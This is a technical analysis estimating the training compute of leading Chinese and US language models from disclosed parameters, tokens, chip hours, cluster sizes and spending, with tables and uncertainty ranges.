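Their 8-bit peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s also looks too low. They use it for MiniMax-M2, the only model in their sample trained in FP8. It is about the peak Epoch AI assumed for the card version of the chip, whereas their 16-bit peak is for the server version. If MiniMax used server chips, the calculation overstates M2's chip time by about 30 per cent.

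For reinforcement learning, the article gives a range of 0.05 to 0.20 in the main text and 0.01 to 0.10 in the appendix, and it does not explain the difference. The middle values are 0.10 and about 0.03, so for the same chip time, the first range gives a compute estimate about three times as high as the second. The simulation may have used the appendix's range, since the appendix describes the simulation in more detail.

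### Why post-training needs chip time

Counting operations works well for pre-training because developers often publish the number of tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of its own training text, and few developers report how much. The compute per token can also differ from the usual eight FLOP per active parameter, because many methods score the text with a second model and some developers discard part of the text before training. A single chip-time figure includes the compute used to generate, score and train on the text.

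The drawback is that utilisation in reinforcement learning is low and hard to guess. In pre-training, the model processes thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, it also has to generate answers one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip fetches parameters from memory and does very little arithmetic with each, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. Generating many answers at once raises utilisation, but some answers are far longer than others, and chips fall idle as the short ones finish.

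The supplement to DeepSeek's Nature article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes further delays. After each stage of writing, scoring or updating, the software moves models out of chip memory to make room for the next stage. Programs that check answers, for example by running code, are also slow, so DeepSeek ran them while the chips did other work.

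### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built the reasoning model R1 from V3 and released it in January 2025. DeepSeek did not give the chip time used to train R1 then, but later published it in the Nature supplement and in a revised version of its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. This took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took another 41,000, and creating data for its supervised fine-tuning took 5,000. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours is 5.5 per cent of the amount used to pre-train V3.

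Strictly, not all of this was part of R1's final training run. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model and used R1-Zero only to generate some example answers. Without R1-Zero, the share falls to 1.7 per cent.

The share of compute is much smaller than the share of chip time, and R1-Zero is a rare case in which outsiders can check this by counting tokens. Its training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million answers. Epoch AI estimated from DeepSeek's charts that the answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over most of the training and reached about 8,000 by the end, so the total was probably between 21 and 43 billion tokens.

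R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took between 6 × 10²¹ and 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, assuming 8 to 12 FLOP per active parameter to allow for attention and for a second model that scores the text. That is 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of V3's training compute, and 2 to 5 per cent of what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak. The range in Denain and Wu's appendix fits this result better than the one in their main text.

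Epoch AI's original estimate for R1-Zero, made before DeepSeek published these details, was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which was between 30 and 100 times too high. Epoch AI assumed that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, as in DeepSeek's earlier work. The actual total number of answers per step was 128 times smaller. Epoch AI named this assumption as its biggest source of uncertainty, but considered an error of only a factor of two.

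Its estimate of chip time was much closer, at about 500,000 GPU-hours compared with the actual 101,000. It had assumed reinforcement learning would run at about the same utilisation as pre-training, and had dismissed figures as low as 5 per cent as unrealistic. Actual utilisation was about 5 per cent or lower, which offset most of the error in the token count.

### MiniMax-M1

MiniMax trained its reasoning model M1 with reinforcement learning on 512 H800s for three weeks, according to *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Three full weeks would be 258,000 GPU-hours. The rental cost MiniMax gives would buy a similar 267,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour.

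MiniMax started from an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, which has 45.9 billion active parameters. Before the reinforcement learning, it trained that model on another 7.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (45.9 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10¹²) = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This leaves out Text-01's original pre-training, which also contributed to M1's abilities, so the percentages for M1 in the following table are upper limits for each assumed utilisation.

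| | DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | MiniMax-M1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 147,000 | 258,000 |
| Compute at 1–10% utilisation | 0.5–5 × 10²² FLOP | 0.9–9 × 10²² FLOP |
| Compute at 5–20% utilisation | 0.3–1.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.5–1.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Pre-training compute compared | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (7.5 trillion extra tokens only) |
| Share at 1–10% utilisation | 0.2–1.6% | 0.4–4% |
| Share at 5–20% utilisation | 0.8–3% | 2–9% |

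Even the highest of these shares would hardly change an efficiency ratio. For reasoning models from the first half of 2025, pre-training compute alone is a good enough estimate of the total, as long as it includes every stage of pre-training.

However, chip time is a poor guide to how much a model learned. MiniMax designed M1's attention layers to reduce the computation needed for long answers, and at 100,000 tokens M1 needs about a quarter of the operations that R1 does. MiniMax also developed a new reinforcement learning algorithm that, on a smaller Qwen model, reached the same mathematics score as a competing method in half as many training steps.

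### Larger reinforcement learning runs

Developers have since done much more reinforcement learning, but the available details are less useful for estimating compute. Moonshot's work on Kimi K3 is the clearest example. According to codepointer's account of the technical report, Moonshot could keep a reinforcement learning experiment with million-token texts within "a few hundred GPUs", and waiting for the model to write can take up about 98 per cent of the time a sandbox is running. But the account gives neither running times nor token counts, and estimating compute from the number of chips requires at least one of them.

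Reinforcement learning would have mattered if it added 10 per cent to K3's pre-training compute, for which the middle estimate was 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 3 per cent utilisation, the extra 10 per cent would take about 16 million GPU-hours on chips as fast as the H800, or 10,000 chips for just over two months. At 10 per cent utilisation, 3,000 chips would be enough for the same period. Moonshot may have used that much chip time across its nine specialist models, but codepointer's account doesn't show whether it did.

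Fuller disclosure is possible. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a much smaller model for Indian languages, lists the GPU-hours for each stage of training on Nvidia's H200 chips. Of about 53,000 GPU-hours, reinforcement learning took 763 and supervised fine-tuning took about 17,200. The developers state that the list leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs, and that the figure for one stage includes time spent starting up and recovering from failures. Similar details for K3 would settle most of the uncertainty about its post-training.

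### Huawei chips and mixed clusters

Training compute is easy to estimate for the H800, because outsiders know the chip's peak throughput and have DeepSeek's measured utilisation. Huawei's AI chips have a different peak, interconnect and software, so there is no good reason to expect 35 per cent utilisation from them. Outsiders need measurements from training runs on Huawei's chips, and few are public.

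Figures for serving models are not a substitute for training figures. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's models on a Huawei system of 384 linked chips and, for comparison, quotes DeepSeek's own speed on H800s, up to 9,213 tokens per second per chip when reading users' prompts. DeepSeek had already processed 56 per cent of those tokens for earlier requests and saved the results, so each chip actually processed 4,026 tokens per second, or about 30 per cent utilisation. Counting the saved tokens would raise that to about 69 per cent. Serving also involves no backward pass and no updates to share between chips, so a chip that does well at it may do worse in training.

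When a developer uses several kinds of chip, the training compute is the sum of the formula's results for each kind. Suppose a developer reports 4,096 chips running for 60 days. If all are H800s at 35 per cent utilisation, the training compute is 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If half are instead chips with half the H800's peak throughput, running at 20 per cent utilisation, the total is 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An outsider who doesn't know the mix of chips could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. The error would be larger if the faster chips had to wait for the slower ones. When the developer publishes active parameters and training tokens, the 6ND formula avoids this problem, because the number of operations doesn't depend on which chips performed them.

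## What the five Chinese developers disclose, and the estimates that follow

Most flagship models from the five Chinese developers have a disclosed active parameter count (N) and training token count (D), so their training compute can be estimated as 6ND. The exceptions are mostly the largest and newest models, which matter most in a comparison with the US frontier.

The table below uses figures from the developers' own reports, model cards and announcements. If a developer made a model by training an earlier one further, the token count includes the earlier model's tokens. The FLOP column covers pre-training only and leaves out the corrections for attention and smaller items. A dash means the estimate doesn't use a figure for that entry.

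The last column uses two of Epoch AI's grades. A model gets "confident" (an error of up to a factor of 3) if the developer published both numbers in the formula, and "likely" (up to a factor of 10) if one of them has to come from similar models.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens (trillions) | Pre-training FLOP | Main gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
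| DeepSeek 67B | Nov 2023 | 67 billion | 67 billion | 2 | 8.0 × 10²³ | none | confident |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | none | confident |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 15.6 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 16.6 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | exact post-training | confident |
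| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
| Qwen-72B | Nov 2023 | 72 billion | 72 billion | 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 72 billion | 72 billion | 18 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Jan 2025 | – | – | over 20 | – | all parameter counts | – |
| Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
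| Qwen3-Max | Sep 2025 | over 1 trillion | 43–94 billion (inferred) | 36 | 0.9–2.0 × 10²⁵ | active parameters | likely |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 36–72 (inferred) | 3.7–7.3 × 10²⁴ | tokens | likely |
| Qwen4-Max | Nov 2026 | – | – | – | – | closed model | – |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | about 30.5 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
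| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 15.5–36 (inferred) | 1.0–2.2 × 10²⁵ | tokens | likely |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Oct 2026 | – | – | – | at least K3's, if built on K3 | added training | – |
| GLM-4.5 | Jul 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | – | – | – | at least GLM-5's, if built on GLM-5 | added training | – |
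| MiniMax-Text-01 | Jan 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 11.4 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
| MiniMax-M1 | Jun 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 18.9 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | none | confident |
| MiniMax-M2 | Oct 2025 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 29.2 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |
| MiniMax-M2.5 and M2.7 | 2026 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 29.2 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | post-training | confident |

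Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5-72B used more than twice as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, which came out three months later. Among the models with complete figures, the mixture-of-experts models that made Chinese developers famous in 2025 also used less compute than Qwen2.5-72B, and the first to use more was DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's figures are the most useful because it gave chip time as well as parameters and tokens for three generations of models. According to its 2024 report on V2, each trillion tokens took 172,800 GPU-hours on H800s, compared with 300,600 for the older 67B model. Comparing those hours with the operation counts implies a utilisation of 38 per cent for the 67B model and 20 per cent for V2. The drop is plausible because V2 was DeepSeek's first large mixture of experts and its chips had to exchange much more data. A compute estimate based only on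 V2's GPU-hours and an assumed utilisation of 35 per cent would have been about 70 per cent too high.

V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, only 4 per cent more than V2, even though it used 76 per cent more parameters per token. The switch to 8-bit arithmetic probably explains much of the improvement in efficiency.

DeepSeek put V3's GPU-hours in the abstract of that model's report, but neither the abstract nor the introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* gives V4's. The V4 report does give exact token counts for both V4 models, the batch sizes, and the steps in which DeepSeek lengthened the training texts.

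It also describes a less smooth training run than V3's, with sudden jumps in the prediction error. After a jump, the training software returned to a slightly earlier point in the run and then routed tokens using a slightly older copy of the parameters, which slowed training by about 20 per cent while it lasted. The 33 trillion figure may leave out tokens that the model processed twice, but DeepSeek calls the overall overhead negligible, so the estimate should still hold.

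V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 3 per cent below the European Union's notification threshold, but that figure excludes attention, some smaller corrections and post-training. Attention and the smaller corrections added about 15 per cent to V3's figure. Attention takes less compute in V4, but with post-training included, the excluded items very probably put V4-Pro above the threshold.

### Alibaba

Alibaba has published less about each new generation of Qwen. For Qwen-72B, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, it gave parameter and token counts but does not appear to have published the chip time for pre-training any of them. The token counts are round numbers, but an error of a trillion tokens would change the Qwen3 estimate by only 3 per cent.

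Training compute is harder to estimate for Alibaba's closed models. In January 2025 the company announced Qwen2.5-Max, a mixture-of-experts model offered only as a service. Alibaba said the model had trained on over 20 trillion tokens but gave no parameter counts. The token count is nearly useless without the number of active parameters, since training on 20 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 20 billion active parameters and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 100 billion.

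For Qwen3-Max, Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion training tokens and a total of more than a trillion parameters, but not how many are active. Among related models, Qwen3-235B uses 9.4 per cent of its parameters for each token and Qwen3.5-397B uses 4.3 per cent. Applied to a trillion parameters, those shares give 94 billion and 43 billion active parameters, so training Qwen3-Max probably took between 9 × 10²⁴ and 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. I would treat this range as rough, because the total could be well above a trillion and the active share varies a lot between designs, as outsiders found with Kimi K3.

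Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, so N is known, but it described the training data only as a significantly larger amount of visual and text tokens than Qwen3's. If that means at least 36 trillion tokens, the run took at least 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper figure in the table assumes that Alibaba doubled the token count again, as it did between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported the launch of Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba says rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba has kept the weights private, so estimating the model's compute from outside is much like estimating that of a closed US model.

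### Moonshot

Moonshot's reports have become more detailed about design and less about scale. *Kimi K2* gives the number of tokens processed, the batch size and the sequence lengths. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2.5* page gives "approximately 15 trillion" further tokens of mixed text and images. Moonshot apparently published no token count for K3. NVIDIA, which also hosts K3, lists the size of the model's text and image training data as undisclosed.

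The design details are enough to check N without the weights. Tim Rots implemented K3 independently from the report and got 104.1 billion active parameters, within 0.1 per cent of Moonshot's 104.2 billion. Rots had to choose values for nine settings that the report's main table leaves out.

The missing token count also makes one of Moonshot's claims hard to test. In K3's model card on Hugging Face, Moonshot claims that the new design has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2. Outsiders can't tell how much more compute K3 used than K2, so they can't tell how much of the improvement in its scores came from better methods.

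Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the company removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. Moonshot may have done a new pre-training run or changed only the later stages of training, and the compute used would differ by something like 10²⁵ FLOP between the two.

### Zhipu

In its 2024 paper on the GLM-4 family, Zhipu reported training the models on about ten trillion tokens but gave no parameter count for the flagship, which customers could use only through Zhipu's service. In July 2025, the company released the weights of GLM-4.5, its best model at the time, and reported a token count of 23 trillion. It also released the weights of GLM-5 and reported a token count of 28.5 trillion.

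The parameter counts in *GLM-5* (2026) follow a different convention from DeepSeek's. They include the extra layer for multi-token prediction and exclude the input embedding and the output layer. An estimate of training compute should also include the extra layer and exclude the input embedding, but it needs the output layer added back. GLM-5 has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens and a width of 6,144, so its output layer has 0.95 billion parameters. Because of multi-token prediction, training uses this layer twice per token, and adding it back raises the estimate by nearly 5 per cent, from 6.8 to 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

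Moonshot used GLM-5.2 as Zhipu's model in the comparisons it published with K3. The version number suggests that GLM-5.2 is GLM-5 with further training. If so, GLM-5's compute is a lower bound on GLM-5.2's, and probably not far below it.

### MiniMax

MiniMax's January 2025 report on MiniMax-Text-01 lists the training tokens by learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the parameters. The model trained on 7.2 trillion tokens at one rate, 3.2 trillion at a lower rate, and a final 1 trillion while the rate fell, which add up to 11.4 trillion. MiniMax reported the chip time for M1's reinforcement learning more directly.

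MiniMax released M2's weights in October 2025 and the full report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, in May 2026. It gives 19.9 trillion tokens for the main phase of pre-training and 9.3 trillion for a second phase that introduced longer texts. By 6ND, M2 took a third as much compute as M1, because it has 9.8 billion active parameters compared with M1's 45.9 billion.

M2 is also the model for which 6ND works worst. It has far fewer active parameters than DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 but full attention in all 62 layers, so the parts that the formula omits make up a bigger share:

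- On texts of 8,000 tokens, the length in the main phase, comparing tokens with one another adds about 32 per cent.
- The output layer adds about 6 per cent, because the matrices in M2's other layers already account for all of the 9.8 billion.
- Multi-token prediction adds about 8 per cent in the main phase and about 24 per cent in the second, when MiniMax went from one extra prediction module to three.

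With these included, M2's pre-training took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 50 per cent more than the 1.7 × 10²⁴ in the table. The true figure is higher, because the second phase included texts of up to 192,000 tokens and MiniMax does not disclose how many. M2 is still one of the smallest runs since 2024, but using the table's figure in an efficiency ratio would overstate MiniMax's efficiency by at least 50 per cent.

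### Updates built on an older base model

Developers rarely pre-train from scratch for every release, so a new version number is weak evidence of how much new computation went into a model. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) counts six models with the V3 architecture that DeepSeek had released by mid-2025, and V3.1 and V3.2 came later.

For an efficiency ratio, an updated model's compute includes all the compute used to train its base, as it did for K2.5. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base model beats V3.2's on most benchmarks. Pre-training V4-Flash's base took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third less than V3.2's cumulative 3.7 × 10²⁴. If V3.2's count covered only the tokens added since V3.1, it would be 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and V3.2 would appear to have used a twelfth as much compute as V4-Flash instead of more.

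An estimate of a company's total compute should include the base model's pre-training only once. Counting V3's pre-training for each of the six models would give 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when it actually took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The added training can also take more compute than its token count suggests. For V3.1, DeepSeek trained V3's base on about 630 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000 and 209 billion in sequences of 128,000. By 6ND, that is 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6 per cent of V3's pre-training compute. But 6ND leaves out attention, which adds 14 per cent for V3 at 4,096 tokens, a share that grows in proportion to sequence length. Including attention slightly more than doubles the compute at 32,000 tokens and multiplies it by about 5.5 at 128,000. This brings the update to roughly 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 17 per cent of V3's pre-training compute. That is still too little to change a "confident" grade,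 but it would matter to anyone measuring what V3.1 gained from the extra compute.

MiniMax presents M2.5 and M2.7 as advances in post-training on the M2 base, and it attributes most of the series' practical ability to post-training. Both models have the same pre-training compute as M2, so all of the improvement from M2 to M2.7 comes from compute that the table omits.

K3, by contrast, does not seem to inherit anything from K2. It has 93 layers to K2's 61, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* traces its arrangement of attention layers to a small Moonshot model, Kimi-Linear-48B. Adding K2's or K2.5's compute to K3's would therefore overstate the compute used to train K3.

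### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

All five developers now train partly on text that other models wrote, and they seldom say how much. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 mentions trillions of synthetic tokens from Qwen2.5 models. Suppose that a dense model with 72 billion parameters wrote 5 trillion of them, which takes only forward passes:

2 × (72 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 15 per cent of Qwen3's pre-training compute. The share would be lower if smaller models generated the data, and some of the models Alibaba used probably were smaller. Generating data is research compute and not part of the final training run, so the table leaves it out. As a result, a developer that relies heavily on generated data will look more efficient than one that doesn't.

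Reinforcement learning is part of the final run. For R1 and M1 it was a few per cent at most, but the developers have since changed both the amount and the method. DeepSeek says in its V3.2 report that its post-training budget exceeded 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training. If DeepSeek measured cost in chip time, and reinforcement learning ran at 5 to 20 per cent utilisation compared with 35 per cent for pre-training, 10 per cent of the cost would be between 1 and 6 per cent of pre-training operations. If it measured cost in operations, the share would be 10 per cent. The true share may be larger in either case, because DeepSeek gives no upper limit.

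Training compute is harder to count for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained one model to match them all using on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model writes an answer, a specialist assigns probabilities to each token, and training moves the final model's probabilities towards the specialist's. This takes at least ten FLOP per active parameter for each token: two to write it, two for the specialist's pass and six for training.

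Each specialist also had its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and for tasks without a checkable answer, the model generated additional text to assess its own attempts. Moonshot's nine specialists for K3 cover three levels of reasoning effort in each of three areas, according to genaiassembling. The compute for all of these specialists counts towards the released model because it could not have been made without them, but nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used.

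### Bounding a missing token count

Kimi K3 is the most important of the models in the table that lack a token count. The earlier range of 15.5 to 50 trillion tokens was based only on K2, and other recent models allow a better estimate.

The high end of the K3 estimate assumed K2's ratio of training tokens to active parameters, but this ratio varies widely between models. K2 trained on 475 tokens per active parameter, V4-Pro on about 670, GLM-5 on about 710, Qwen3-235B on about 1,640 and MiniMax-M2 on nearly 3,000. V4-Flash's ratio is 3.7 times V4-Pro's because it has fewer active parameters and DeepSeek trained both models on almost the same amount of text. Applying M2's ratio to K3 would give 310 trillion tokens, which is far too many to be plausible.

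The token counts themselves are much closer together. Excluding updates, the models released between April 2025 and mid-2026 with published counts were trained on between 15.5 trillion tokens (K2) and 36 trillion (Qwen3). GLM-5, M2 and both V4 models fall between 28 and 33 trillion. Developers seem to use about as much good text as they have, whatever the size of the model. So it makes more sense to borrow a sibling model's token count than its ratio.

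For the low case, K2's count still works and gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as before. For the high case, Qwen3 has the largest published count:

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The earlier middle estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to 27 trillion tokens, which is close to the number used to train GLM-5 and M2, so it stays the same. The top of the range falls from 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

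The low case looks less likely than the high one. Moonshot had already put about 30.5 trillion tokens through K2 and K2.5 by January 2026, so it had the text. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot also argues in the K3 report that open models had fallen behind in pre-training, where progress comes from bigger models and more data. Given that view, it would be unlikely to train a model with three times the active parameters on no more text than in 2025.

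Moonshot could have repeated its best data several times or produced far more synthetic text than its rivals, in which case 50 trillion tokens would be quite possible. K3 therefore stays at "likely" in the table, even though its range spans little more than a factor of two. The range excludes post-training.

### Growth from 2023 to 2026

At the end of 2023, the largest training run by any of the five developers was Qwen-72B, at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The middle estimate for K3 is 13 times as high. The two models were released just over two and a half years apart, so the largest run grew about 2.7-fold a year. The low and high estimates for K3 give annual growth of 2.1-fold and 3.0-fold, respectively.

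Without the models that have inferred values, the series ends at V4-Pro and total growth is 7.5 times, or a little over two times a year. DeepSeek's own models provide another check, since the company published parameters and tokens for both the 67B model and V4-Pro. Its largest run grew 12 times, again about 2.7 times a year. A growth rate of between two and three times a year therefore does not depend on the guess about K3's tokens.

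The timing of the growth between the end points is much less certain. Among models with complete figures, nearly all of the growth came in the ten months between Qwen-72B and Qwen2.5-72B, when the largest run grew six-fold. It then grew by only a quarter up to V4-Pro. This would fit with chip controls holding Chinese developers back through 2025, or with developers switching to mixture-of-experts models and no longer needing such large runs.

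But either account could be wrong, depending on how much compute Qwen3-Max used. If it took 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest Chinese run had already reached K3's level by September 2025, and growth up to then was about 4.5 times a year. If it took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, there was a real plateau. The two estimates differ because they assume different active parameter counts for Qwen3-Max, and Alibaba has never published the actual figure.

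The end point may also be too low. Qwen4-Max and K3.1 Pro are newer than K3, and either could have used more training compute. So could a model from a Chinese company outside the five, such as ByteDance.

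## Estimating the compute of US models that disclose little

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of most leading Chinese models to within a factor of three, but they can rarely do so for the leading US models. Epoch AI rates its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as "likely", meaning within a factor of 10, and its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as "speculative", meaning within a factor of 31. It has no estimate for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro or any of the Claude 4 models.

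The error in an efficiency ratio comes mostly from the less certain of its two figures. If the Chinese figure could be wrong by a factor of 3 and the US figure by a factor of 10, and the errors are independent, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of about 13. Knowing the Chinese figure exactly would only reduce that to 10.

### US models with published figures

Some US developers publish the parameter and token counts needed for the 6ND formula, or report their chip time. In the table, the compute figures for the Llama models and gpt-oss come from Epoch AI, and the other two figures come from the 6ND formula.

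| Model | Developer | Release | Active parameters | Tokens (trillions) | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | Jul 2023 | 70 billion | 2 | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | Jun 2024 | 340 billion | 9 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | Apr 2025 | 17 billion | about 40 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Apr 2025 | 17 billion | about 22 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
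| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 5.1 billion | – | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI | Nov 2025 | 32 billion | about 6 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Llama 3.1-405B is the most useful of these for judging closed models, because it was a very large run and Meta reported its chip time, 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. That implies a utilisation of 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the same as for DeepSeek-V3.

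Meta's next models took far less compute, with Maverick using about a seventeenth as much as Llama 3.1-405B. However, Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one, according to Epoch AI, and the table leaves out the larger model's compute.

The figure for gpt-oss-120b is weaker than its "confident" grade suggests. OpenAI said only that the model trained on trillions of tokens, but it reported that training took 2.1 million H100-hours. Running at full 16-bit speed for that long, the chips could have performed 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch's figure is 65 per cent of that, a higher share than large runs normally reach. It is 33 per cent of the 8-bit peak, so Epoch probably assumed 8-bit training.

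At 5.1 billion active parameters, using 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 160 trillion training tokens, several times more than any developer has reported. Thompson (2026), an independent analyst who publishes size estimates for hundreds of models, lists 30 trillion, which would give only 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the gap, since it uses a lot of chip time for little arithmetic. A range from 0.9 to 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP seems safer than either figure.

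### Clusters and run lengths

For closed models, the best evidence usually concerns the chips. Data centres are hard to hide, and companies often boast about them.

OpenAI released GPT‑4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) calls it the company's largest chat model yet but doesn't give its size. To work out what the training cost, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It based the cluster estimate partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Each range is meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value.

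Converting these inputs to FLOP also requires a utilisation rate, and the table uses Epoch's usual range of 30 to 50 per cent. The middle value for each input is the geometric mean of its low and high values.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |

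The middle estimate is:

63,000 × (122 × 86,400) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.39 = 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. Treating them as independent narrows the result to between 1.4 and 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 1.8 either way.

That range may be too narrow, because it depends on having found the right buildings. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. If Epoch's cluster estimate misses a second site of the same size, the true figure is twice as high.

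The method also works for xAI, which publicised its Colossus cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. Epoch estimates Grok 3's training compute at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 39 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take about 105 days to do this, a plausible training time for a flagship model.

### Company statements and spending

Companies sometimes disclose one of the numbers needed to estimate compute. In November 2025, xAI's chief executive said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 had 6 trillion, according to Thompson. These appear to be total parameters, and compute can't be calculated from them without the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. The statement implies that Grok 4 reused Grok 3's base model or one of the same size. If it reused the base model, the 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP difference between Epoch's figures for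 the two would have to be additional post-training.

Version numbers can also help estimate compute. Up to GPT-4, each whole-number generation of GPT used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, uses this pattern to estimate the compute of later models. Half a generation would then mean 10 times as much compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used 2.1 × 10²⁶, close to the estimate from chips.

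The same rule fails badly for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP if the trend had continued. Epoch's estimate is about a fifteenth of that.

Spending is more useful as a ceiling on compute. According to documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, the company expected to spend 3 billion dollars that year on compute for training models. It also reported 1 billion for research compute, spread over several years, which Epoch converted to 2 billion for 2024. At 2 dollars per H100-hour and 39 per cent utilisation, the total of 5 billion would buy about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That covers all of OpenAI's training runs and experiments that year, so no single model can have used more.

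### Price, speed and factual recall

A chip has to read a model's active parameters from memory for each token it generates, so larger models are slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware. Outsiders can therefore try to estimate a model's size from its price and speed.

But prices reflect more than running costs. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o per input token, but 15 times as much per output token (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). If GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters, as Thompson assumes, GPT-4.5 would have 6 trillion based on input prices and 3 trillion based on output prices. OpenAI also charged six times as much for o1 as for GPT-4o, although many analysts think o1 was built on GPT-4o and so is the same size.

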